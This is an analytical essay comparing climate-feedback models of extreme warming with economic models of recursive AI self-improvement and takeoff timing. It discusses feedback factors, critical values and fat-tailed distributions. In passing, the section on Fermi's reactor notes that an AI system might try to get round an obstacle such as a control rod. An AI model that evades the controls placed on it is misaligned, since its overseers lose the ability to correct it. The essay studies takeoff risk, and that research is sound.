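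Uncertainty about the sign of a raises the risk of extreme warming. If each extreme value has a 50% chance, the chance of exceeding 8 °C is about 10%, compared with 6% when a is zero. Bloch-Johnson and colleagues found the same effect when they recalculated three estimates based on observed warming. Depending on a, the chance that two doublings of carbon dioxide would cause more than 8 °C of warming ranged from 2% to 13% in one study, 1% to 20% in another and 11% to 61% in the third. Even a distribution of a centred on zero raised the risk in all three.

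They also suspected that the published range of a is biased. Modellers tend to discard climate models that never settle because they look broken. In one experiment that ran a Japanese model with many different settings, a fifth of the versions had not stabilised 70 years after a doubling, and the researchers left them out. However, a high f and a negative a may not occur together in reality. For instance, if f is high because warming removes low clouds, that feedback must weaken once few clouds are left.

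Later evidence suggests that feedbacks amplify warming more as temperature rises. In *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence*, Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues compared 14 climate models. In 13 of them, each further doubling of carbon dioxide caused more warming than the last, mostly for this reason. The linear formula is therefore more likely to understate the risk of very high warming than to exaggerate it, at least for large increases in carbon dioxide.

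### Equally likely in what?

A prior is the starting belief in a Bayesian calculation. Roe and Baker's formula in effect uses a uniform prior on f, which treats all values as equally likely, while some earlier studies used a uniform prior on sensitivity. Sensitivities between 2 and 4 °C correspond to feedback factors from 0.4 to 0.7, and sensitivities between 10 and 20 °C to feedback factors from 0.88 to 0.94. A uniform prior on f therefore makes the lower range five times as likely as the higher one, while a uniform prior on sensitivity reverses that ratio.

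The choice of prior can outweigh weak data. Suppose the data give an estimate for f of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. With a uniform prior on f, the chance of a sensitivity above 8 °C is about 6%. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the chance is 12% if the prior stops at 10 °C and 32% if it stops at 20 °C.

Frame and colleagues argued in 2005 that someone who knows nothing about climate sensitivity should use a prior spread evenly over its possible values. Annan and Hargreaves objected in 2011 that such a prior is far from neutral. If it runs from 0 to 20 °C, it assigns a 75% chance to sensitivity above 5 °C, which no climate scientist believed even before the modern data existed.

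*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) adds a more physical objection. Sensitivity depends on the sum of several feedbacks, and a uniform prior on sensitivity puts that sum close to the critical value much more often than independent feedbacks would. To build such a prior, Sherwood and colleagues had to assume that the feedbacks offset each other, with a correlation of −0.83 between each one and the sum of the rest. Under that assumption, evidence about sea ice would change the estimate of cloud feedback, with no physical reason for the link.

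This seems a strong case for putting the prior on feedbacks, but that choice is not neutral either, since it makes high sensitivities unlikely before anyone looks at the data. The better remedy is to gather enough data that the prior matters less. With all their evidence, Sherwood and colleagues found a 95th percentile of 4.7 °C under the uniform prior on feedbacks and 5.7 °C under the uniform prior on sensitivity. Without the evidence on individual feedbacks, the two were 5.2 and 6.9 °C.

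### Combining the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues used evidence from studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. They estimated the warming that would follow a sudden increase in carbon dioxide if the feedbacks of the first 150 years persisted. This is slightly lower than full equilibrium warming.

The studies of individual feedbacks alone imply that the planet sheds 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That is 39% of the 3.3 watts it would shed without feedbacks, so f is 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After thirteen years of work on feedbacks, the stated uncertainty in f was about the same as the 0.13 Roe and Baker had used. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Roe and Baker's came from disagreement between models, while the newer one also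 draws on satellite data and detailed cloud simulations and is meant to allow for errors that all models share.

Combining this evidence with the other kinds narrowed the range. Adding the record of historical warming to the feedback studies gives a 90% range of 2.2 to 6.9 °C. Also adding evidence from past climates lowers the top of the range to 4.7 °C.

Past cold periods provide most of the evidence against high climate sensitivity. At the peak of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was 3 to 7 °C colder than in recent pre-industrial times. Air bubbles in ice cores record the greenhouse gases of the period, so researchers know the change in heating fairly well, and it was large. The estimate of sensitivity therefore divides by a number well away from zero, which modern observations could not provide. A sensitivity of 6 °C would require the ice age to have been 7 °C colder,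 at the extreme end of the estimates, and the ice sheets to have reflected less than half as much sunlight as most studies find.

All this assumes that the three kinds of evidence do not share the same errors. Sherwood and colleagues found one serious candidate for a shared error, which is that the tropical oceans have warmed in a pattern climate models do not reproduce. If the models are wrong about the long-term pattern, the error affects both the feedback studies and the reading of historical warming. Allowing for this modestly widened the 90% range based on those two sources, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. In a harsher test that left out whole categories of evidence, dropping the historical record made almost no difference to the upper end of the range, but dropping all evidence from past climates raised the 95th percentile from 4.7 to 6.4 °C.

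In 2021 the IPCC drew on the same approach and gave a best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. Its likely range in 2013 was 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Meanwhile, according to Sherwood and colleagues, the range across climate models widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next, so the IPCC's narrower range does not come from the models.

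### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newest evidence for high sensitivity came from the same past climates that earlier studies had used to set its upper limit. New reconstructions put the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago with carbon dioxide near today's level, at 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, up from about 3 °C in earlier work. Taken at face value, that implies a sensitivity of 4.8 °C. Another group got the same figure from reconstructions showing a colder last ice age than previously estimated.

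Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, argue that this reading is wrong because the strength of feedbacks depends on where the warming occurs. In the Pliocene, smaller ice sheets, different topography and more vegetation concentrated the warming in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic. Warming there breaks up low clouds, which lets in more sunlight. The researchers ran five atmospheric models with the reconstructed temperatures, and in all five the feedbacks were more strongly amplifying than under the warming pattern that carbon dioxide alone produces. Correcting for this, and for a similar effect of the ice sheets in the last ice age, gives a median climate sensitivity of 2.8 °C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C.

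The direction of the correction is believable because all five models agree on it. The size is less certain because few temperature records survive from the Pliocene Southern Ocean, the region that matters most. It is also unclear how much of the warming there carbon dioxide alone would eventually have caused.

Satellite studies of clouds disagree about which way to revise the estimate. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, found that models contain too little cloud ice. As the world warms, ice in clouds turns to liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight, so models with too little ice underestimate this cooling effect. Correcting for this lowered the median from 3.2 to 3.0 °C and gave a 90% range of 2.2 to 4.5 °C. The correction relies on a relationship across only eight models, though the relationship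 held when the team left out each model in turn. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026) used observations to constrain the feedbacks from low and high clouds and found that the constrained feedbacks imply a higher sensitivity, but the result depended substantially on how they combined the evidence.

Other work provides evidence against low values. Frontiers Planet Prize's *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* describes a comparison of climate models with satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet. The measurements are evidence against models with low sensitivity, while many high-sensitivity models match them well. Mühlhaus, Steinert and Wunderling (2026), in *Observationally constrained climate sensitivity implies high climate tipping risk*, cite a recent observational lower limit of 2.9 °C. The median from Cooper and colleagues is below that limit, so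 the two results are hard to reconcile.

The record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised the same suspicion. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included those years in an estimate of the transient response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled. They got about 1.8 °C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate. But the transient response is less informative about the tail than equilibrium sensitivity, because very high warming takes a long time to develop.

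### What is left near the critical value

The last column of this table shows the feedback factor implied by the top of each 90% range, assuming 1.2 °C of warming without feedbacks.

| Estimate | Median (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) | f at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Baker's example | 3.4 | 2.5–5.3 | 2.1–8.8 | 0.86 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, uniform prior on feedbacks | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 | 0.74 |
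| Sherwood and colleagues, uniform prior on sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 | 0.79 |
| IPCC 2021 | 3 | 2.5–4 | 2–5 | 0.76 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.4–3.4 | 2.1–4.0 | 0.70 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3.0 | 2.5–3.7 | 2.2–4.5 | 0.73 |

The two 2026 estimates and the main result of the 2020 assessment all have a standard deviation of about 0.08 in f, although the 2026 estimates look tighter. Cooper and colleagues get a lower upper limit for sensitivity because they centre f further below one, where sensitivity rises more slowly with f. If the centre moved back up, as the work on low and high clouds suggests it might, most of the lost tail would return.

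A bell curve for f with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.08 reproduces the main result of Sherwood and colleagues to within about 0.1 °C at every percentile they report. Under this curve, the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5 °C is between 3% and 4%, down from 20% in Roe and Baker's example. The chance that it exceeds 8 °C falls from 6% to 0.2%, and the chance that f reaches one falls from 0.4% to around one in a million. The tail index is still one in principle, because the density at f = 1 is positive, but the power law now describes events too unlikely to matter.

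The figure of one in a million depends on assuming a bell curve, though. Sherwood and colleagues worried that bell curves make surprises look too unlikely, so they replaced many of those in their calculation with Student's t distributions, which look similar in the middle but have heavier tails. The 90% range only widened from 2.3–4.7 to 2.2–4.9 °C. Making the same change directly to f has a much larger effect on the far tail. A t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to give the same 90% range as the bell curve, puts the chance of more than 8 °C at 0.8%. It puts the chance that f reaches one at about one in a thousand, which is about a thousand times higher than with the bell curve. Yet the two curves never differ by much more than 0.1 °C at the percentiles that Sherwood and colleagues report.

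## What is the critical value in models of AI research?

I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that because machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He showed that a feedback loop exists but did not say how strong it is. If each improvement were a fixed fraction of the one before, the total would stay finite, as warming does when f is below one.

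Fifteen years earlier, Alan Turing (1950) had asked about the strength of the loop by comparing minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance from a stray neutron dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but offered no evidence either way and described the passage as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

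Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, developed the comparison using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Each time the team pulled a control rod further out, k rose towards one, and the neutron level climbed and then levelled off. The gain formula applies here with k in place of f, so at k = 0.9994, each neutron from outside would produce a total of about 1,700. The team then raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

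The neutron level doubled that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky used k to sort opinions about AI. If returns on thinking grow only as the logarithm of the effort, k is well below one and self-improvement soon practically stops. For example, 100 units of work would yield an improvement of 4.61 units, and reinvesting that would raise the yield only to 4.65. With k slightly above one, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and with k far above one there is an explosion. He was not arguing by analogy, and pointed out some differences between AI and Fermi's pile. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would become critical between its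 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but nobody understood thinking well enough to do a similar calculation for AI. An AI system might also try to get round an obstacle, which uranium does not do with a control rod.

The philosopher David Chalmers came closest to the climate scientists' feedback factor, f. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he said the key issue is whether an increase of δ in a system's intelligence leads to an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design, which would be a feedback factor of exactly one. No published work seems to connect AI takeoff with Roe and Baker's result, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures.

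### The growth equation

Chalmers's condition is hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. Recent models mostly track software efficiency, A, instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a system that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

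Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here Ȧ is the rate at which A increases, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is the returns to research effort. It is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52%. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

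growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same. For any positive β, a fixed team of human researchers therefore makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. Industries from farming to semiconductors have kept up steady growth only by continually increasing their research effort.

AI changes this if it can supply the effort. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In the version that Ord sets out, AI does all the research, so L is the available computing power C multiplied by A. Substituting this into the equation gives

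growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the sign of λ − β determines how growth changes over time. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up research more than using up easy ideas slows it down, so growth accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is steady and exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the critical value is r = 1.

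The table shows what this means for software whose first doubling in efficiency takes six months. In every row, β is 0.5 and computing power is fixed.

| λ | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 11 months | 84 months | never |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 months | 45 months | 90 months |
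| 1.0 | 2.0 | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |

When r is above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it means the equation must fail before that time is reached. Whether r is above or below one makes less difference to the earlier doublings. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 84 months at r = 0.8 and 45 months at r = 1.2, a difference of less than a factor of two.

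Ord also uses r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is the total power of A in the equation for Ȧ. His r and the ratio λ/β both equal one when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.2, so estimates of r can be compared directly only if they use the same definition.

He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, if Ȧ equals A × log A, growth accelerates forever but A is finite at every date. The power of A that best describes this curve is always above one, but it falls towards one as A grows. The singularity therefore requires the power to stay far enough above one, which the standard equation guarantees by holding λ and β constant.

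### What crossing the critical value requires

In the Jones equation, full automation of AI research lets us replace L with C × A, but whether growth then accelerates still depends on r. People often treat full automation itself as the critical value. Part of the confusion is over the term "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI progress, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and refer to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

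Full automation could still cause a large one-off jump in speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. At λ = 0.6, ten times the research effort would make progress four times as fast. But the extra effort raises C, a constant multiplier on the growth rate, and leaves r unchanged. At r = 0.8, progress would speed up suddenly and then slow down.

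*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction in a more general model. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI research, comparable to the reproduction number of a disease. It is the boost that a small gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the Jones equation, it is λ/β. More money, chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress does not prove that the process has become self-amplifying. Slow progress does not rule it out either, because just above the critical value the amplification is so weak that it looks like ordinary acceleration.

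History offers a way to estimate r before full automation arrives. If research effort has grown steadily for a long time, the growth rate of A also settles down, and it can stay constant only if L^λ and A^β grow equally fast. That gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of research effort

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode. If software efficiency has historically grown faster than the research effort behind it, r is above one. The estimate assumes that an AI researcher's work adds to progress as a human's does, with the same duplication and the same decline in easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues openly make this assumption so that they can use historical data. It could fail in either direction, since a million copies of one system might duplicate each other's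 work more than a million people would, or they might coordinate better.

### Adding up the loops

AI research, like the climate, has more than one feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues draw it as a network of quantities connected by arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths together.

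Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find new ones. This loop has a strength of 1 − β in the Jones equation. In the second, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find new algorithms faster. Suppose β is 0.5, 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.8%. The direct loop then has a strength of 0.5, and the loop through capabilities has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. They add up to 0.9, which is below the critical value of 1, so growth slows down.

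The climate feedback factor is likewise a sum of feedbacks, each of which is a product of links. If any link is zero, the whole feedback is zero. For example, if AI systems became far more capable in general but no better at finding algorithms, the loop through capabilities would contribute nothing.

We can rearrange the condition by moving the direct loop to the other side:

(strength of the loop through capabilities) / (1 − strength of the direct loop) > 1

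In the example this is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is the equivalent of r. Dividing by one minus the direct loop applies the gain formula again, because the direct loop amplifies whatever the other loop contributes. But the last step is now to compare the result with one, rather than to calculate an amount of amplification.

Passing one also does not guarantee that the capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy will accelerate along with the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition. Broad capabilities might lag behind if, for example, they need data that better algorithms cannot replace.

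### Feedback through money and other laboratories

The analysis so far holds computing power fixed, as does the definition of a software intelligence explosion. In reality, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Suppose a 1% gain in capabilities raises revenue by 0.4%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capabilities by 0.6%. This loop adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the earlier 0.8, bringing the total to 1.04, which is above the critical value. Revenue also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which raises the total further. An AI system that is below the critical value with fixed hardware can therefore exceed it when the hardware grows. Climate gains similarly depend on the choice of baseline. The loops through revenue are slower, though, so they matter less for a takeoff that lasts only months.

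Adding the feedback loops by hand becomes difficult when several quantities build up at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The table below gives invented elasticities for two sectors, software and chip design, showing how a 1% improvement in each affects the pace of progress in both.

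| | Pace of software progress | Pace of chip progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| 1% better chips | +0.5% | +0.6% |

Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below one. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. This 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales a particular mix of improvements without changing their proportions, and the dominant eigenvalue is the largest one. When the sectors differ in strength, the mix is no longer half and half, but the test for acceleration is still whether the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere were enough to push the eigenvalue above one.

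Burtsev applies the same test to competing laboratories. If ten laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.4, and each gains another 0.07 from each of the other nine through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the number for the whole group is 0.4 + 9 × 0.07 = 1.03. Progress then amplifies itself across the industry, even though every laboratory, measured alone, appears well below the critical value. An estimate of r from one company's internal data could miss this effect.

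### When the weaker feedback decides

All these models let a strong feedback make up for a weak one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI research does not work like that. In the Jones equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. For the same reason, more copies of an AI system may not make up for tasks it cannot do.

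His model therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. Software progress increases both efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, and capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. Tadepalli measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another with a number between zero and one, written s here, which he sets at 0.61. With unlimited AI labour, total research could then rise to at most

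(human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1−s))

times what the human researchers could do alone. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is about 6 times, and if it can do 90%, about 370 times. If only capability improves, the limit rises, but a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks and never gets near it.

Each of the two improvements has its own returns to research:

efficiency returns = λη/β

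capability returns = λμ/((1 − s)β)

The efficiency return, η, is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the overall level of AI technology rises by 1%. The capability return, μ, is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks with the same rise. A software intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above one, so the smaller one determines whether it happens. If η is 0.8 and μ is 3, progress eventually fades, and it would still fade if μ were 30. Raising η to 1.1 would prevent this.

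This model does not require full automation either. Progress can accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough, even though it never reaches zero.

The weakest-link rule and the sum of loops are compatible because they apply over different periods. At any given moment, both efficiency and capability affect the pace of research, and a total elasticity above one means that growth is accelerating. Over time, the slower of the two increasingly holds back research, and the total settles at a value that depends only on the slower one. A company could therefore measure a total above one during a temporary spurt. Tadepalli's condition is thus the better guide to whether an acceleration will last, provided that tasks are hard to substitute for one another and the elasticities stay constant. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training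 and experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even if both conditions hold.

### How closely do the two systems match?

The climate feedback factor f is the ratio of the heat that feedbacks trap to the heat that a warmer planet would otherwise shed. In AI research, the returns to research r are the ratio of the boost research gets from better software to the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Both have a critical value of one, where the amplifying effect equals the opposing one.

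Even the gain formula carries over in one case. Suppose AI does all the research and computing power keeps growing at a steady rate. If r is below one, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually settles at

r/(1 − r) × growth rate of computing power

Without feedback from software to research effort, software efficiency would eventually grow at r times the growth rate of computing power. The feedback multiplies that rate by 1/(1 − r). If computing power doubles once a year and r is 0.8, software efficiency eventually doubles four times a year instead of 0.8 times. This gain applies to a growth rate, whereas the climate's gain applies to a temperature.

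A warmer planet loses more heat until it reaches a new balance. In the Jones equation with fixed computing power, research slows as ideas get harder to find, but nothing makes software worse again, so software efficiency, A, keeps growing forever even when r is below one. In the table of doubling times, software at r = 0.8 still becomes a thousand times as efficient within seven years.

The systems also differ above the critical value. The climate formula has no valid answer there, and warming would continue until the feedbacks ran out. The ice feedback, for example, stops once all the ice has melted, according to the climate website Skeptical Science. The growth equation has a solution up to the singularity when r is above one, and forecasters use it to describe a takeoff.

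| Climate | AI research | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Extra carbon dioxide starts the warming | Growth in computing power or human effort adds to progress | Partly: a software intelligence explosion needs no further outside push |
| Temperature | Software efficiency, A | Poorly: temperature settles at f below one, but A keeps growing at any r |
| Feedback factor, f | Returns to research, r = λ/β | Well: both compare an amplifying effect with an opposing one |
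| Heat lost to space | Ideas getting harder to find, β | Partly: heat loss restores a balance, but harder ideas only slow progress |
| Gain, 1/(1 − f) | 1/(1 − r) | Only for the long-run growth rate of A, with r below one and computing power growing steadily |
| At f = 1, no finite equilibrium | At r = 1, steady exponential growth | Poorly: with fixed computing power, nothing becomes infinite at r = 1 |
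| Above one, the formula has no meaning | Above one, growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity | Poorly: the AI equation still works for a while |
| Feedback factors add up | Loops add up, or combine through an eigenvalue | Well, unless research tasks are hard to substitute, in which case the weaker return decides |

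## Which measure of AI takeoff gets the fat tail?

Davidson and colleagues forecast takeoff speed as a waiting time, and in their simulation a singularity arrives within six years. Chan and colleagues forecast a growth rate at a given date. They estimate that about 17 months after full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. Both measures depend on how far the feedback is from a critical value, but in different ways, so the same uncertainty about the returns to research, r, can produce a fat tail of very fast growth, a fat tail of very long waits, or no fat tail.

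The table gives results for a model in which λ and β are constant, improvements take effect immediately, and software efficiency has no upper limit.

| Measure | Computing power | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate that software settles at, r below one | growing steadily | fat, on the fast side |
| Wait for the singularity, r above one | fixed | fat, on the slow side |
| Wait for the singularity, r above one | growing steadily | thin |
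| Wait for a thousandfold gain in efficiency | fixed | thin |
| Growth rate at a fixed date | fixed | fat, on the fast side |
| Efficiency at a fixed date | fixed | fat, on the fast side |
| Logarithm of efficiency at a fixed date | fixed | thin, except that the singularity may already have passed |

To put numbers on these tails, we need a distribution for r. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. It matches a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094, which Chan and colleagues quote for one area of AI research. Li and colleagues set β at 1.01 and the starting growth rate of software efficiency, g, at 0.154 a month, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.5 months. They present their results as illustrations, not forecasts, and the interval comes from limited historical data.

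Under this prior, the median of r is 1.23 and the chance that r exceeds one is 74%. The density at the critical value sets the size of the tails. It is about 1.0 here, compared with 0.08 for the feedback factor in Roe and Baker's example. Tadepalli's newer estimate for one of his two returns is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so it also puts plenty of probability close to one.

### Growth below the critical value

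When computing power grows at a steady rate n and r is below one, software efficiency settles at the growth rate already given, rn/(1 − r). At that rate, the push from extra computing power, λn, equals the drag from harder ideas, which is (β − λ) times the growth rate of A. As with the gain, only a thin strip of values just below one produces rates above some high level x. The strip is about n/x wide, so

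P(settled growth rate > x) ≈ p(1) × n / x

where p(1) is the density of r at one. This is the climate result again, with a tail index of one and an infinite mean.

In the prior, there is a 26% chance that r is below one. In those cases, the median settled rate is about 6 times the growth rate of computing power. The chance that the settled rate exceeds 10 times the growth rate of computing power is 33%, falling to 3.8% for 100 times and 0.4% for 1,000 times. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 times divides the probability by almost exactly ten.

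But the far tail describes impossible events. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If software growth settled at ten times that exponential rate, efficiency would rise about 150,000-fold a year. At a hundred times the rate, it would rise by a factor of about 10⁵² a year. Growth also takes time to settle, especially when r is close to one.

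A larger problem is that the formula seldom applies. In the climate example, almost no probability lies above the critical value, but here 74% does, and in those cases growth never settles.

### The wait for a singularity

Now hold computing power fixed and suppose r is above one. Write G for the current growth rate of software efficiency. Because G is proportional to A^(λ−β), and λ − β equals β(r − 1), each 1% rise in A raises G by β(r − 1)%. Since A itself grows at rate G, the growth rate obeys

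Ġ = β(r − 1) × G²

This is easier to follow through the reciprocal, 1/G, which falls by the same amount, β(r − 1), every month. It starts at 1/g and reaches zero, where growth becomes infinite, after

T = 1 / (β(r − 1)g)

For example, Chan and colleagues' central estimates of λ and β give an r of 1.386. With the starting growth rate above, 1/g is 6.5 months and falls by 0.39 each month, so it reaches zero after 16.7 months. If 4.5 months is instead the actual length of the first doubling, during which growth is already speeding up, 1/g reaches zero after 19.0 months.

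The wait depends on how far r is above one:

| r | Wait for the singularity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 months |
| 1.5 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 32 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 11 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |

The formula again divides by the distance to the critical value, but the result is now a time, so a small distance means a long wait. The wait exceeds x when r lies between 1 and 1 + 1/(βgx). That gives

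P(T > x, given r above one) ≈ p(1) / (βg × P(r > 1)) × 1/x

so the fat tail is on the slow side. With the example prior, the constant in front of 1/x is 8.67 months.

Li and colleagues proved this result, their Proposition 4.6, for a model in which improvements also arrive at random times. They call the argument routine but had not found the result stated for such a model. It implies that if r is above one, the singularity is certain to arrive at a finite date, even though the average wait is infinite. Half of the waits are shorter than 17.3 months, but 15% exceed five years. That share roughly halves each time the threshold doubles, to 7.4% at ten years, 3.7% at 20, and 1.8% at 40.

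These probabilities halve each time the wait doubles because the power law already holds at five years, where 8.67/x is within 4% of the exact value. The critical value is near the centre of the distribution here, so the power law covers waits that people plan for. In Roe and Baker's example, the critical value was far from the centre, so the power law held only above 40 °C.

The same distribution has a thin tail on the fast side, because a short wait requires a large r and the prior makes large values rare. If r is above one, the chance that the singularity arrives within six months is 7%, and the chance that it arrives within three months is about 0.25%.

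Changing the starting growth rate scales every wait by the same factor and leaves the tail index unchanged. If full automation initially made research four times as fast, the median wait would fall from 17.3 to 4.3 months, and the chance of waiting more than five years would fall from 15% to 3.7%.

### Luck is not enough to make a fat tail

Research progresses less smoothly than the growth equation implies, so a takeoff could also be slow because good ideas happen to come late. Li and colleagues worked out how much this matters when r is known. In their model, each improvement multiplies software efficiency by a fixed factor and arrives after a random wait, which gets shorter on average as the software improves. The singularity is certain if r is above one and impossible otherwise, so randomness affects only when it arrives.

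They kept r at 1.386 and varied the size of the improvements:

| Each improvement raises efficiency by | Average wait (months) | 90% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

Random variation in timing averages out when progress consists of many small steps, but a few big steps produce a wide range of takeoff times. Even then, the upper tail of the distribution falls exponentially, because the slowest takeoffs in this model are mostly ones where the first improvement came late, and the chance of a very late first improvement shrinks by a constant factor with each additional month.

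The table below compares that tail with the one from uncertainty about r. The middle column shows results for smooth progress under the example prior, and includes only cases with r above one. The right-hand column shows results for a known r of 1.386, with each improvement doubling efficiency.

| Wait longer than | r uncertain | r known, improvements at random times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 37% | 21% |
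| 5 years | 15% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 1 in 4 billion |

At two years, not knowing r and random timing are comparable sources of uncertainty. At ten years, almost all the probability comes from not knowing r. Adding random timing to an uncertain r changes neither the exponent nor the constant in the power law.

Improvements of very unequal size do not produce a fat tail either. Li and colleagues considered improvements whose sizes follow a power law, so that one breakthrough can outweigh thousands of ordinary ideas. The waiting time then follows a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail. More generally, they showed that when r is known and above one, the waiting time has a finite mean and variance however the sizes are distributed.

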